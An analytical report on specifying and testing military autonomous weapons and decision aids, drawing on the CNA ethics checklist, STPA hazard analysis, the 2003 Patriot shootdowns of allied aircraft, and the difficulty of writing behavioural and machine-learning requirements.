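1. Under these conditions, the system shall label at least 99% of marked vehicles as protected before it is able to fire at them.
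2. Under the same conditions, the system shall label no more than 2% of vehicles without an emblem as protected.
3. The system shall not fire at a vehicle that it has labelled as protected.
4. The system shall alert the operator within one second of labelling a vehicle as protected.
5. Whenever the distance, light or visibility is outside the stated limits, the system shall not fire at any vehicle unless the operator has approved that target.

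Because the five requirements are separate, a tester can fail the system on one and pass it on another. The fifth is easy to forget, but without it the weapon could still attack in fog, where nobody has specified how well it must recognise an emblem.

A programme manager can't get these numbers from the list of questions. Engineers would have to choose the distances by working out how far away the weapon is when it decides to fire. Someone would also have to decide whether failing to recognise one marked ambulance in a hundred is tolerable. Even a system that met all five requirements might attack an ambulance that had lost its markings. The law of war still protects such an ambulance, so the buyer would need further requirements to cover it.

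### Some questions convert better than others

Stumborg and colleagues describe their questions as measurable and testable, and most have yes-or-no answers. This works well for questions about records. A requirement that the system shall record every command it receives is nearly ready for a contract, because testers can send a thousand commands and check that each one appears in the log.

Questions about perception and judgement take much more work, as the Red Cross example shows, and some describe abilities that developers may be unable to deliver. In 2021, Stumborg and colleagues thought that building a system able to distinguish benign from hostile intentions would probably require extensive basic research. They recommended that the department fund research into the abilities on the list that were missing. If a programme office puts one of these abilities into a contract too early, the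 requirement isn't feasible, and the contractor will either fail to meet it or interpret it in a way that makes it easy to meet.

Many other questions are about people, such as whether commanders understand that AI can be brittle, meaning it may fail in situations slightly different from those it was designed for. A supplier can't promise what a commander will understand, so this question belongs in a training plan. Stumborg and colleagues similarly note that the acquisition system puts requirements on machines and not on their operators, so they want contracts to require "ethical use enablers", features that help people use the system ethically.

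Some questions in a risk assessment should be answered "no". Stumborg and colleagues suggest that the department could define "traceable" as a "yes" to all 53 questions about pre-operational audit logs. But seven of those questions are about whether the programme has done something worrying, such as obtaining a waiver from safety rules or using code of doubtful origin, so a system that met this definition would have a very bad history. This is easy to correct, but someone has to read each question and decide what a good answer would be before turning it into a requirement.

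The groups can also mislead a manager who is buying a decision-support system. Stumborg and colleagues exclude software that doesn't use force from the group on protected people and objects, and put it under civil and natural rights. Much of the civil and natural rights group suits software that decides a sailor's pay better than software that helps select targets. For instance, it includes questions about whether people know that the system is in use and can opt out, and an army is very unlikely to offer enemy soldiers that notice or choice.

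The Red Cross question applies to a program that recommends targets as much as to a weapon, because an officer may act on the program's mistake. The third requirement in the illustration would have to change, since the program can't fire. The program might instead have to keep the vehicle off its list of recommended targets and show the officer a picture of the emblem. The manager would also need a question from the civil rights group about whether developers have looked for automation bias, the tendency of operators to accept a machine's decisions without thinking. The manager can find both questions only by reading the whole list, which is slow.

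### What a checklist does well and badly

The main advantage of the list is its breadth. Only two of the documents that the team read mention the ability to recognise surrender, so a programme office that read a dozen of them could easily have missed it. The list also includes many objections from people who want to ban the office's product, which the office is unlikely to look for itself. Programmes can reuse the list instead of starting from nothing. If managers write down their answers, investigators can find out after an accident whether anyone had considered the danger. Programmes can also use the list while governments are still arguing about whether autonomous weapons need human judgement or human control.

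Stumborg and colleagues give two reasons for not ranking the questions on the list. First, a question's importance depends on the mission. Recognising a shipwrecked sailor matters at sea but not in a desert. Second, the number of documents that mention a concern is a poor guide to its importance. Few documents mention surrender, though it clearly matters in many situations, while the basic principles of the law of war come up constantly because everyone cites the same law.

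These are good reasons not to publish one ranking for every system. But a programme manager still has to rank the questions to separate thresholds from objectives. The only general guidance is that threats to health and safety come first, and many of the questions in a list about weapons involve such threats. The manager could borrow the severity and probability scales from the safety standard, or ask how much damage each failure could do before someone stopped it. Either method would give a reason for ranking a question about medical emblems above one about the format of a log.

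A manager who works through the questions one at a time can also miss problems that arise from the answers in combination. The list has separate questions about whether the system can alert its operator to malfunctions, changes in its surroundings, unexpected behaviour, unclear instructions and attempts to hijack it. Each alert is sensible on its own, but an operator watching six drones could get dozens in a minute and overlook the one about an ambulance. The list does include a question about overburdening the operator, but the manager still has to notice that the answers to the other questions cause the overload.

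Box-ticking is another problem. At five minutes a question, 565 questions would take about 47 hours, so an official with a deadline has an incentive to write "yes" each time. CNA says developers and commanders must answer all 565, but according to the study, using every question in every situation is impractical. The study's approach is better, though a manager can also get through the list quickly by deciding that awkward questions don't apply. A programme could make both shortcuts harder by requiring evidence for each "yes", such as a test report, and a written reason for each discarded question.

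A careful team may still miss dangers that aren't on the list. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York says in its guidance, *1.1 Identifying hazards*, that standard techniques such as checklists will often work, particularly when a machine takes over a well-understood human task in a closed environment. Teams need more guidance when the environment is open or the machine behaves in new ways. A warehouse robot that moves boxes along marked lanes is close to the first case, and a drone that hunts for lorries on a battlefield is clearly the second. The centre also points out that nobody can prove a team has found every hazard.

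It is hard to say how much these weaknesses matter in practice. Stumborg and colleagues asked experts to comment on the list but did not report trying it on a real programme. A fair trial would give several teams the same proposed weapon, give only some of them the list, and compare the dangers they found and the requirements they wrote.

### Did the department adopt it?

Stumborg and colleagues recommended making the presence of ethical use enablers a mandatory key performance parameter for every intelligent autonomous system. They argued that a contractor who misses a contractual requirement generally doesn't get paid, whereas a policy that can't be enforced seldom achieves its aim. They also wanted the department to maintain their questions as a Joint Autonomy Risk Elements List, modelled on an existing catalogue of military tasks that the department updates every quarter and planners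 use to choose the tasks for each mission. Most of the new list would be public so that companies, academics and critics could suggest changes.

It is unclear whether the department adopted the key performance parameter. It does not appear to have published a joint list under the proposed name, and CNA does not appear to have published a revised set of questions. The study did circulate within the Navy, and the Naval Postgraduate School's *Scuttlebutt Disclaimer* quotes its summary, but that doesn't mean any programme has used it. The proposal was designed for the joint requirements process that Pentagon leaders have since ordered closed, so a mandatory parameter would now have to go through a different process.

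Stumborg and colleagues called their list a first draft and expected it to change with policy and technology. The published version dates from December 2021, before the department issued its current directive on autonomous weapons. It has no question about whether software that summarises intelligence reports might invent a fact, which is now an obvious concern for a decision-support system. A programme office using the list today has to add such questions itself.

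## What does hazard analysis add to a list of risks?

A checklist can miss a danger that arises only when several parts of a system act together. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a test in which a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front, as instructed, and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software could substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed, but apparently nobody knew this. No part of the aircraft had failed, but an antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position.

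System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a way to look for such dangers before they cause an accident. It treats safety as a matter of control. An accident can follow if a person or software gives a command that is wrong for the situation, or if the equipment doesn't carry out a good one. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends STPA, among other methods, partly because it covers software, people and organisations as well as broken parts.

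### The steps of the analysis

The analysis begins with losses, which are outcomes that the people with a stake in the system can't accept. These can include death, a failed mission or a leaked secret. The analysts then name the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. For a landing aircraft, one hazard is that it slows down too little. A wet runway isn't a hazard, because the designers can't control the weather. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to list no more than about seven to ten hazards and to avoid the word "unsafe", since "the aircraft is in an unsafe state" doesn't tell anyone what to prevent. Reversing a hazard gives a first constraint, in this case that the aircraft must slow down enough after landing.

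Next, the analysts draw who controls what. They place each controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a computer, above the things it controls. Arrows pointing down show commands and arrows pointing up show feedback. Every controller has rules for choosing commands and a picture of the current situation, which the handbook calls a process model. In software, the process model is a set of stored values. The analysts use each controller's duties to work out what information it needs, and therefore what feedback it must receive. For example, a brake computer that must pulse the brakes during a skid needs the speed of the wheels. If no arrow in the drawing carries the wheel speed, the analysts have found a flaw before anyone builds the computer.

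The analysts then take each command and look for circumstances that would make it dangerous. There are four possibilities, shown here for automatic brakes:

- The controller doesn't give the command. The computer fails to brake after landing.
- The controller gives the command when it shouldn't. The computer brakes during take-off.
- The controller gives the command at the wrong time. The computer brakes too long after touchdown.
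- The controller stops the command too soon or applies it for too long. The computer releases the brakes while the aircraft is still moving fast.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) identifies unsafe control actions, which are actions or omissions by a controller that could lead to a hazard in particular circumstances. Analysts must state the circumstances, because braking an aircraft is dangerous during take-off and essential after landing. They record the action even if the design already has a safeguard against it, since the safeguard may not work. Reversing an unsafe control action gives a constraint on the controller, such as "the computer must apply the brakes within a set number of seconds after touchdown". STPA can supply the wording of this requirement, but engineers have to get the number of seconds from another source, because the STPA handbook leaves it to be determined.

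The last step is to find loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen. On a wet runway, the wheels may slide without turning. If the software relies on wheel speed to detect a landing, it will treat the aircraft as still airborne and won't brake. A scenario can also start with a correct command, such as one that never reaches the brakes because of a wiring error. The analysts write a constraint against each scenario, and these are usually more useful to designers than the constraints from the previous step. For the wet runway, designers might need a way to detect landing that doesn't depend on the wheels turning.

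### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an air-defence system that the US Army uses against missiles and aircraft. Each battery has a radar, launchers and a crew at a control station. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles, according to a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence department. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

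On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait had begun to descend when a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. The battery signalled the aircraft to identify itself, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry investigated, and the Ministry of Defence published its conclusions in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

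The board concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence, but that those rules didn't protect friendly aircraft well enough. It also found problems in four areas that matter for requirements.

- Classification: the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq.
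- Identification: friendly aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which replies automatically to a radio signal. The coalition used an encrypted version, Mode 4, and an unencrypted version, Mode 1. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not show. The battery could send Mode 4 signals but did not have the codes for Mode 1.
- Communications: the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.
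- Training: Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats and had little preparation for false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

If the Tornado's IFF had lost all power, it might not have answered a Mode 1 signal either. The board still thought the missing codes had made the accident more likely.

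Accounts of the Tornado shootdown differ on its main cause. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's IFF. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and speed were probably enough to cause the shootdown, although other safeguards might have prevented it. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) carried an early report that the Tornado had come back outside the zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The British board, which had the aircraft's data recorder, found that the Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures. It criticised the planners for writing those procedures without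 considering where the Patriot batteries were and how far their missiles could reach.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The public knows much less about this case. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings about operators at two Patriot batteries. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, both batteries had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, and soldiers had violated the standard launch procedures. The published summary gave no reason for the mistake. The Defense Science Board adds that one of the two aircraft lost in 2003 had been classified as a ballistic missile. That aircraft must have been the F/A-18, since the Tornado's symbol was for an anti-radiation missile.

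In a third incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar had targeted the aircraft. The crew had reportedly left the battery to operate automatically while they took cover.

The task force identified three general shortfalls. Mode 4 identification performed very poorly, air-defence systems shared too little information, and Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to the war. Its designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days it engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Breaking Defense reports that two of Patriot's 11 launches shot down allied aircraft. That is an alarming rate per launch, though it amounts to about one loss per 20,000 coalition flights.

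### Who controlled the battery?

An analyst can arrange the inquiry's findings as a control structure. The table simplifies the real chain of command and starts with the controllers at the top.

| Controller | Main commands | What it needed to know | What was missing in the Tornado case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air operations centre | Routes for aircraft and directions for air defence | Where the batteries were and how far they could fire | Routes that took the batteries into account |
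| Battalion headquarters | Orders to the battery, such as "hold fire" | What the battery was about to attack | A direct voice and data link |
| Battery crew | Launch or wait | Whether the object was a missile or a friendly aircraft | The wider air picture, Mode 1 codes and practice with false alarms |
| Patriot software | Launch, when in automatic mode | The object's identity and flight path | Criteria that could separate a descending jet from a missile |
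| Tornado crew | Change route or follow the procedure for failed IFF | Whether their IFF was working | A cockpit warning |

The British board describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning without a full connection to its headquarters. In the sense this report uses for weapons, Patriot's autonomy depended on its mode. When the crew ordered the launch, the software worked much like a decision-support system. In automatic mode, Patriot could select and engage targets by itself.

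The difference between the modes may be smaller than it looks. Hawley (2017) attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's efforts to make Patriot operators more vigilant afterwards, argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* recounts that a major general responsible for army air defence also complained of "unwarranted trust in automation". A control structure makes this problem visible because it shows a crew's authority to refuse a launch separately from the feedback that would give them a reason to refuse.

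### From unsafe commands to requirements

Each of the four kinds of unsafe control action has an example in the events of 2003:

- Wrongly given: the crew launches a missile at a friendly aircraft.
- Given too early: the crew launches at an unidentified object when they could still safely wait.
- Not given: battalion headquarters doesn't order the battery to hold fire when it is about to attack a friendly aircraft.
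- Applied too long: the crew leaves the battery in automatic mode while friendly aircraft are in range and nobody is watching the screen.

Reversing the first example gives "the crew must not launch at a friendly aircraft". This is true but would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew thought they were firing at a missile. The analyst has to ask why they thought so, and one reason is the broad classification criteria. That leads to a software requirement, such as this one with invented numbers: "When an object gives no IFF reply, the software shall classify it as a missile in no more than 1 in 1,000 recorded landings by friendly aircraft, and in at least 99% of simulated attacks by missiles that the enemy is known to have."

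Testers could check this by replaying flight recordings. The second half is important because a contractor could meet the first half with software that never recognises a missile. Tighter criteria may also cause the software to miss a missile that nobody knows the enemy has, and the designers can't know which country the army will fight in twenty years. The buyer would therefore also need to require that trained soldiers can load and check new criteria within, say, 24 hours.

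To prevent the early launch, both the display and the crew's training need to change. A crew that sees an incoming missile but doesn't know how long it can wait has good reason to fire at once. The requirement could be: "The display shall show how many seconds remain before the last moment at which a launch can still protect the battery." The crew could use that time to look for a change in the flight path or to call headquarters. Waiting may leave no time for a second shot if the first one misses, so commanders would have to decide how much of the minute to use for waiting.

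Scharre argues that controlling an autonomous system requires being able to predict when it will go wrong and correct it when it does. The display would help with correction. For prediction, the crew would need practice with false alarms, so a training requirement might be: "In simulator trials, the crew shall withhold fire from at least 19 of 20 friendly aircraft that the software has labelled as missiles, and shall fire in time at 19 of 20 real missiles." The army would have to meet this requirement, which should measure what crews can do, because a unit can complete its training without performing well enough. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that one unit training on new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006 completed its training events but did not reach its performance objectives.

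The missing order to hold fire suggests an obvious requirement for the data link: "The link shall send every object classified as a threat to battalion headquarters within two seconds, and shall deliver an order to hold fire within two seconds." A link could pass that test at the factory and make no difference to the Tornado, because the equipment was still in transit. The analyst therefore needs a further requirement for a battery that has no link: "If the data link is down or any IFF code in use is missing, the display shall warn the crew and name what is missing." Without such a warning, a crew might take the lack of an IFF reply as a sign that an aircraft was hostile, when their own battery had been unable to interrogate it in Mode 1. The rules of engagement would also have to specify what an isolated battery may fire at.

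The automatic mode is the hardest to address. The software could return to manual control if an operator doesn't answer a prompt within 30 seconds. But the crew in the F-16 incident had reportedly gone to take cover, which is when they might most want the battery to defend itself. A compromise would let an unattended battery fire only at objects classified as ballistic missiles. This would protect an aircraft misclassified as an anti-radiation missile, as the Tornado was, but not one misclassified as a ballistic missile, as the F/A-18 was. The limit still depends on the software's classification. Hawley reports in *Controlling armed robots* that the army has slowly moved away from the fully automatic mode.

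### What could an analyst have written beforehand?

All these requirements were reconstructed with hindsight. The inquiries had already identified what went wrong, which made the analysis far easier than it would have been before the war.

An analyst could have foreseen the requirements for the data link and the missing codes. Leveson and Thomas include lost communications among the ordinary causes they tell analysts to consider. IFF failures were also well known. Procedures already existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, and the Defense Science Board notes that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises. An analyst could also have noticed that a crew with no practice in spotting false alarms would have trouble spotting one.

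The classification requirement would have been harder to write. Anyone who asked whether a landing jet could meet the criteria for a missile could have written a general version, and engineers could have tested this with recorded flights. But they could fit the criteria to Iraq's missiles only once the army expected to fight Iraq. Similarly, planners preparing the air campaign could predict that friendly aircraft would vastly outnumber enemy missiles, but this was probably not predictable when the designers first chose a largely automatic system.

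The published findings on the F/A-18 shootdown don't explain why two batteries made the same mistake, so even in hindsight we can't derive a specific requirement from them. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes operators seeing false targets that the system identified as incoming ballistic missiles. That would justify a requirement on false targets, but it doesn't prove that a false target caused the shootdown.

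Writing down a danger also doesn't ensure that anyone deals with it. The task force was "puzzled" that the known problems with Mode 4 had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. A full analysis of Patriot might have produced hundreds of scenarios, including one in which IFF gave no response, but someone would still have had to decide that this one deserved money before the others.

### STPA, fault trees and checklists

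Fault trees are an older way to analyse hazards. Engineers start with an accident and work back through the combinations of events that could cause it. If they know the probability of each event, they can calculate the probability of the accident.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Patriot's software misclassifies one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a missile, that an aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system fails to reply one time in 100, and that crews fire at one in ten of the objects that are labelled as missiles and don't reply. If these events are independent, the chance of a shootdown is one in a million for each encounter. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, and two million encounters would lead to about two shootdowns.

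The events aren't independent, though. Crews who have learned to trust the software may fire nearly every time, which would raise the expected number of shootdowns to about 20. The first two events are linked as well, because the software used the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a missile. A fault tree can include these links if the engineers notice them. STPA helps them notice because they have to trace where each controller gets its information.

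Leveson and Thomas give an example of how wrong calculated failure rates can be. A manufacturer calculated that cells in an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The battery fault also cut power to a system for clearing the smoke, so the safeguard stopped working when it was needed.

The table also includes failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers take each part in turn and ask how it could fail.

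| Method | Where it starts | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | An accident, traced back to its causes | Gives a probability if there are good data | Often misses accidents in which every part works as designed |
| Failure modes and effects analysis | Each part and the ways it can fail | Thorough about broken parts | Says little about how working parts interact |
| Checklist | Concerns that people have already raised | Broad, cheap to reuse and able to cover law and ethics | Considers concerns separately |
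| STPA | Commands and feedback | Covers interactions between people, software and equipment | Gives no probabilities and depends on the analysts' drawing |

The Tornado case suits more than one of these methods. The aircraft's IFF was faulty, and a fault tree could have included that. But the battery's software applied its criteria correctly and the crew obeyed their rules. A checklist such as CNA's might have prompted someone to ask about training or lost communications, but not to ask whether the crew could tell a silent aircraft from a missing code.

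STPA gives no probabilities, so it can't by itself provide the risk level that an official has to accept under MIL-STD-882E. Engineers can separately estimate the severity and probability of the scenarios it produces. Where they have no reliable probability, a design constraint may be more useful than a guessed one.

The results also depend heavily on who does the work. If analysts of Patriot leave the Tornado's crew out of the drawing, they won't ask whether the cockpit shows that the IFF has failed. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that the quality of results can vary widely with the team's experience of STPA and the involvement of system experts. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, to help beginners who get stuck and let reviewers find gaps. These aims suggest that the existing method doesn't reliably lead every team to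 the same scenarios.

Leveson and Thomas claim that, in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found and many more. They also claim it took much less time and money. Their handbook gives no figures for these comparisons, and they have an obvious interest in the method, so a buyer shouldn't treat the claims as settled.

The guidebook summarises a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas on an uncrewed military aircraft controlled by a neural network, software that learns its behaviour from data. A team of experts applied STPA after the aircraft had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but before its flight tests. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. For example, it was sometimes unclear how control should pass between the software and a human, and the manoeuvre meant to make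 that handover safe might itself be dangerous.

The analysis found fifty issues, which is a lot for an aircraft that had already passed its safety checks. But no second team used another method, so it is unclear how many of them any fresh group of experts would have spotted. The guidebook also doesn't describe the aircraft as armed, and the analysis may work less well on the choice of targets than on flying. The team joined late, so its changes were to how people tested the aircraft. It found, among other things, that the protection against flying outside safe limits was inadequate. A programme that learned this before signing the contract could have made better protection a requirement.

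## Why are requirements for behaviour hard to write?

STPA can show which commands need limits, but someone still has to describe how the system should behave. For most weapons, requirements writers could leave behaviour to the crew. A tank's specification covers its speed, armour and gun, and the crew decides when to advance, hide or hold fire, drawing on training and combat experience. Middleton attributes the difficulty of specifying autonomy to this division of labour. Without a crew, the system has to supply the judgement and tactics, so the requirements have to cover them too.

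Requirements for behaviour cover how a system perceives, decides and acts across situations. They are hard to write partly because people leave so much unsaid. The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems notes that military plans for using a system traditionally omit many assumptions because human readers can infer them. A human driver told to follow the lead vehicle doesn't need to hear "unless it falls into a river", but a requirement for software has to state that exception.

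The guidebook doesn't cover decision aids that take no physical action, but buyers of these aids have a similar problem. An officer makes the final decision, but the software determines which targets or plans the officer sees first.

### Five abilities that a crew used to supply

Middleton goes through the abilities that an autonomous system may need and asks how anyone could specify them. Most of the questions have no answer yet. Here they are for a ground vehicle that travels with a manned force:

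- Perception: the vehicle has to work out where it is and what is around it, including enemies who are trying to fool it. How accurate must it be, when nobody can list all the surroundings and decoys it will meet?
- Reasoning: it has to draw conclusions, such as that freshly dug earth on a road may hide a mine. Can the buyer state every condition that should affect a conclusion?
- Planning: it has to choose between more courses of action than anyone could check. What counts as a good decision when priorities compete and the information is uncertain?
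- Learning: it may have to improve with experience. How can a buyer specify what it should learn from events that haven't happened?
- Coordination: it has to work with other vehicles. How can a tester verify that it cooperates well when the possible scenarios are limitless?

In the guidebook's example of learning that goes wrong, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might help in a forest but would be a serious handicap on bare earth. If a system keeps learning after delivery, a test result describes it only as it was on the day of the test. A buyer could require the software to stay fixed between approved updates, but the vehicle would then be slower to adapt to an enemy who changes tactics. Middleton counts this kind of adaptation as another problem that nobody knows how to specify.

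Testers also lack established measures of behaviour. They know how to measure weight, speed and explosive force, but any existing measures of reasoning or coordination were designed to assess people.

### How behavioural requirements go wrong

According to the guidebook, requirements for hardware, power and communications are manageable, but those for autonomous behaviour often aren't. It lists several common faults. The examples in this table are invented and concern a drone that hunts for enemy lorries.

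| Fault | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | "The drone shall avoid harming civilians." | It doesn't tell the designer what the drone must recognise or do |
| Too narrow | "The drone shall not fire at white vans with a red cross on the roof." | It leaves out every other kind of ambulance |
| Incomplete | "The drone shall return to base if it loses its radio link." | The drone may not have enough fuel to get back |
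| Inconsistent | "The drone shall keep its target in view" and "The drone shall stay behind the ridge until it fires." | The ridge may hide the target |
| Subjective | "The drone shall respond appropriately to surrender." | Two testers may disagree about what is appropriate |
| Untestable | "The drone shall cope with any situation." | No set of tests could show this |

The guidebook shows how a team can end up with such requirements, using the example of a robot arm that must pick up a tool and avoid the other objects around it. Systems engineers who don't specialise in autonomy may write that the arm shall not contact objects and also that it shall grasp the tool, although the tool is an object. They may then list the objects to avoid, but the list can't include everything that might enter the workspace, so an arm that knocks over an unlisted coffee cup would still comply. If the engineers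 keep adding detail, they eventually leave the autonomy designer nothing to design.

The process can also go the other way, with reviewers striking out each statement about behaviour because it is untestable or not specific enough. Only the most general statements remain, and the designer can't tell from them what the arm needs to do.

Requirements for behaviour are hard to write mainly because the writers don't know what situations the system will meet. The same action can be right in one situation and wrong in another, so a complete requirement would have to list the available actions and the circumstances that call for each.

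To avoid these failures, the guidebook recommends involving people who have developed and tested autonomous behaviour. They should start from the military need and ask for the minimum capability that meets it. As in any performance specification, they should leave the method to the developer unless the method matters, because people tend to assume a machine should do a job the way a person would. They should also set out which decisions belong to the system, record the operating conditions they have assumed and check the requirements for conflicts.

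For the robot arm, the result might be, again with invented numbers: "The arm shall pick up the tool that the operator has selected. It shall not push against anything else with a force of more than 2 newtons. If it cannot find a way to do this within 30 seconds, it shall stop and tell the operator." This version makes an exception for the tool, needs no list of objects, and leaves the designer free to choose the arm's path. It still isn't complete, because a light push could tip over a full test tube.

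The guidebook acknowledges that its approach takes more effort at the start and needs specialists, and that some goals are hard to express in numbers. It also calls for requirements that are clear and testable, yet flexible enough to cover failures that nobody has documented. Writers will often have to trade clarity and testability against flexibility.

### From "95% of maneuver operations" to metres and seconds

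Middleton works through the example of an imaginary combat vehicle that screens a manned force. The vehicle looks for mines, armour, artillery and aircraft, warns the force about them and jams the enemy's electronics. To do this, it has to keep its place in the formation. In a first attempt at the requirement, the vehicle shall move to its assigned position and maintain it "for 95% of maneuver operations".

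This might do for an early document about military needs, but a tester couldn't use it. It doesn't specify how far the vehicle can be from its assigned point and still count as in position. The 95% could refer to time, distance or the number of operations. A vehicle that kept perfect formation in 19 operations and drove off in the wrong direction in the twentieth could pass.

Middleton replaces the sentence with eight statements, which this table condenses. The "neighbour" is the nearest friendly manoeuvre vehicle.

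| Situation | What the autonomous vehicle must do |
|---|---|
| In formation | Stay 400–800 m from its neighbour across the line of travel and 600–1,200 m along it |
| The neighbour starts or stops | Do the same within 10 seconds |
| Moving | Match the neighbour's speed to within 5 m/s and its direction to within 10 degrees |
| Jamming a threat | Line up with the best direction for jamming, without leaving the position limits |
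| Moving into position | Obey separate safety rules on manoeuvres and obstacles |
| Out of position | Start moving into position within 10 seconds, at more than 10 m/s |
| Out of position | Send a message that says where it is and why |
| The neighbour's position is unavailable | Send a message that gives its own position |

A tester can now measure the distances, times and speeds. Middleton also recommends recording the actual spacing, the spacing the vehicle calculated and any safety warnings throughout the test, because the percentage of time in position would not show how far out of position the vehicle was or what caused the error.

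If the vehicle is 1,500 metres behind its neighbour but has calculated 1,100, the developers need to fix its perception. If it has correctly calculated 1,500 and is driving round a ditch, it may be working as intended. If it is 1,210 metres behind, the users may decide that the limit is too strict. A separate measure of effectiveness compares the vehicle's position with the best position for jamming, to show whether keeping formation helped the force.

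### Where the better version breaks down

Some statements in the rewritten requirement conflict, although Middleton presents it as unambiguous. For example, if the force is crossing rough ground at 4 m/s and the autonomous vehicle has fallen 1,400 metres behind, the vehicle is out of position and must catch up at more than 10 m/s. But it must also match its neighbour's speed to within 5 m/s, which limits it to 9 m/s. These two rules conflict whenever the neighbour is moving at 5 m/s (18 km/h) or less. If the neighbour halts, the vehicle must both stop and start moving into position within 10 seconds.

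Suppose the vehicle is 1,300 metres ahead of a neighbour moving at 8 m/s. It should slow down and let the neighbour close the gap. But the rules require it to exceed 10 m/s while it is out of position and to keep within 10 degrees of its neighbour's direction. If it obeys both rules, it pulls further ahead by nearly two metres every second.

The distances also don't specify a direction, so a vehicle could meet them by following the force at a safe distance, where it would be a poor screen against an enemy in front.

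The writer can fix these problems by applying the speed-matching rule only when the vehicle is already in position and by adding the word "ahead" to the distances. But eight statements make 28 pairs to check for conflicts, and every correction can create a new one.

It is harder to find cases in which the statements are consistent but the result is tactically wrong. If artillery fire forces the neighbour to halt, the autonomous vehicle must halt too, perhaps in the open. If a broken track disables the neighbour while the rest of the force drives on, the autonomous vehicle stays with the disabled vehicle for as long as that is the nearest one, and the rest of the force loses its screen. If the force is hiding from the enemy, a radio message from the autonomous vehicle that it is out of position could reveal the force.

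Middleton's other example has a similar weakness. The first draft says that the vehicle shall use "adequate" jamming on priority threats while minimising the power it transmits. The improved version lists the threats in a table, in order of priority. The vehicle must jam at least four of them at once when friendly forces are within 130% of a threat's range. When no threat in the table is that close, it must transmit less than half a watt. If the only threat nearby is a new missile radar that isn't in the table, the vehicle must stay below that limit even while the radar tracks the force. A commander can change the order of priorities, but the power limit has no exception for unlisted threats. The first draft would have let the vehicle jam the new radar, although a tester couldn't have checked whether the jamming was "adequate".

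Requirements for behaviour are hard to write because testers can't check a vague requirement, and a precise one can be wrong in cases its author didn't imagine. Armies can give human crews imperfect rules because a crew can recognise when a rule no longer serves its purpose.

A contract could state the system's purpose, such as keeping enemy radars from tracking the force, alongside the numerical requirements. A measure of effectiveness would then test whether the system achieves that purpose. The contractor would build to the numerical requirements, and trials against an inventive opponent could reveal where meeting them defeats the purpose. But a contractor could reasonably object to failing a trial after meeting every numerical requirement, so the contract would have to specify in advance who pays for the changes.

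### What machine learning adds

A programmer could turn most of the formation rules directly into code, but no one writes the rules by which a neural network recognises a tank. Developers train the network on thousands of labelled pictures until its answers mostly match the labels, so the pictures serve as part of the specification. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a trained model as a "learned specification derived from data", which means that a system can behave wrongly even when its code is correct. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that stops for anything of a certain shade of red because its network has learned to identify stop signs by colour alone.

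Training data can leave out important conditions, as a US Air Force test shows. Developers had trained an experimental program to find a single missile from an oblique angle, according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*. The Air Force then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly overhead. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program estimated it was right 90% of the time, but the true figure was nearer 25%. A requirement to "recognise missiles" would not have specified the angle, even though the training pictures had in effect limited the program to one.

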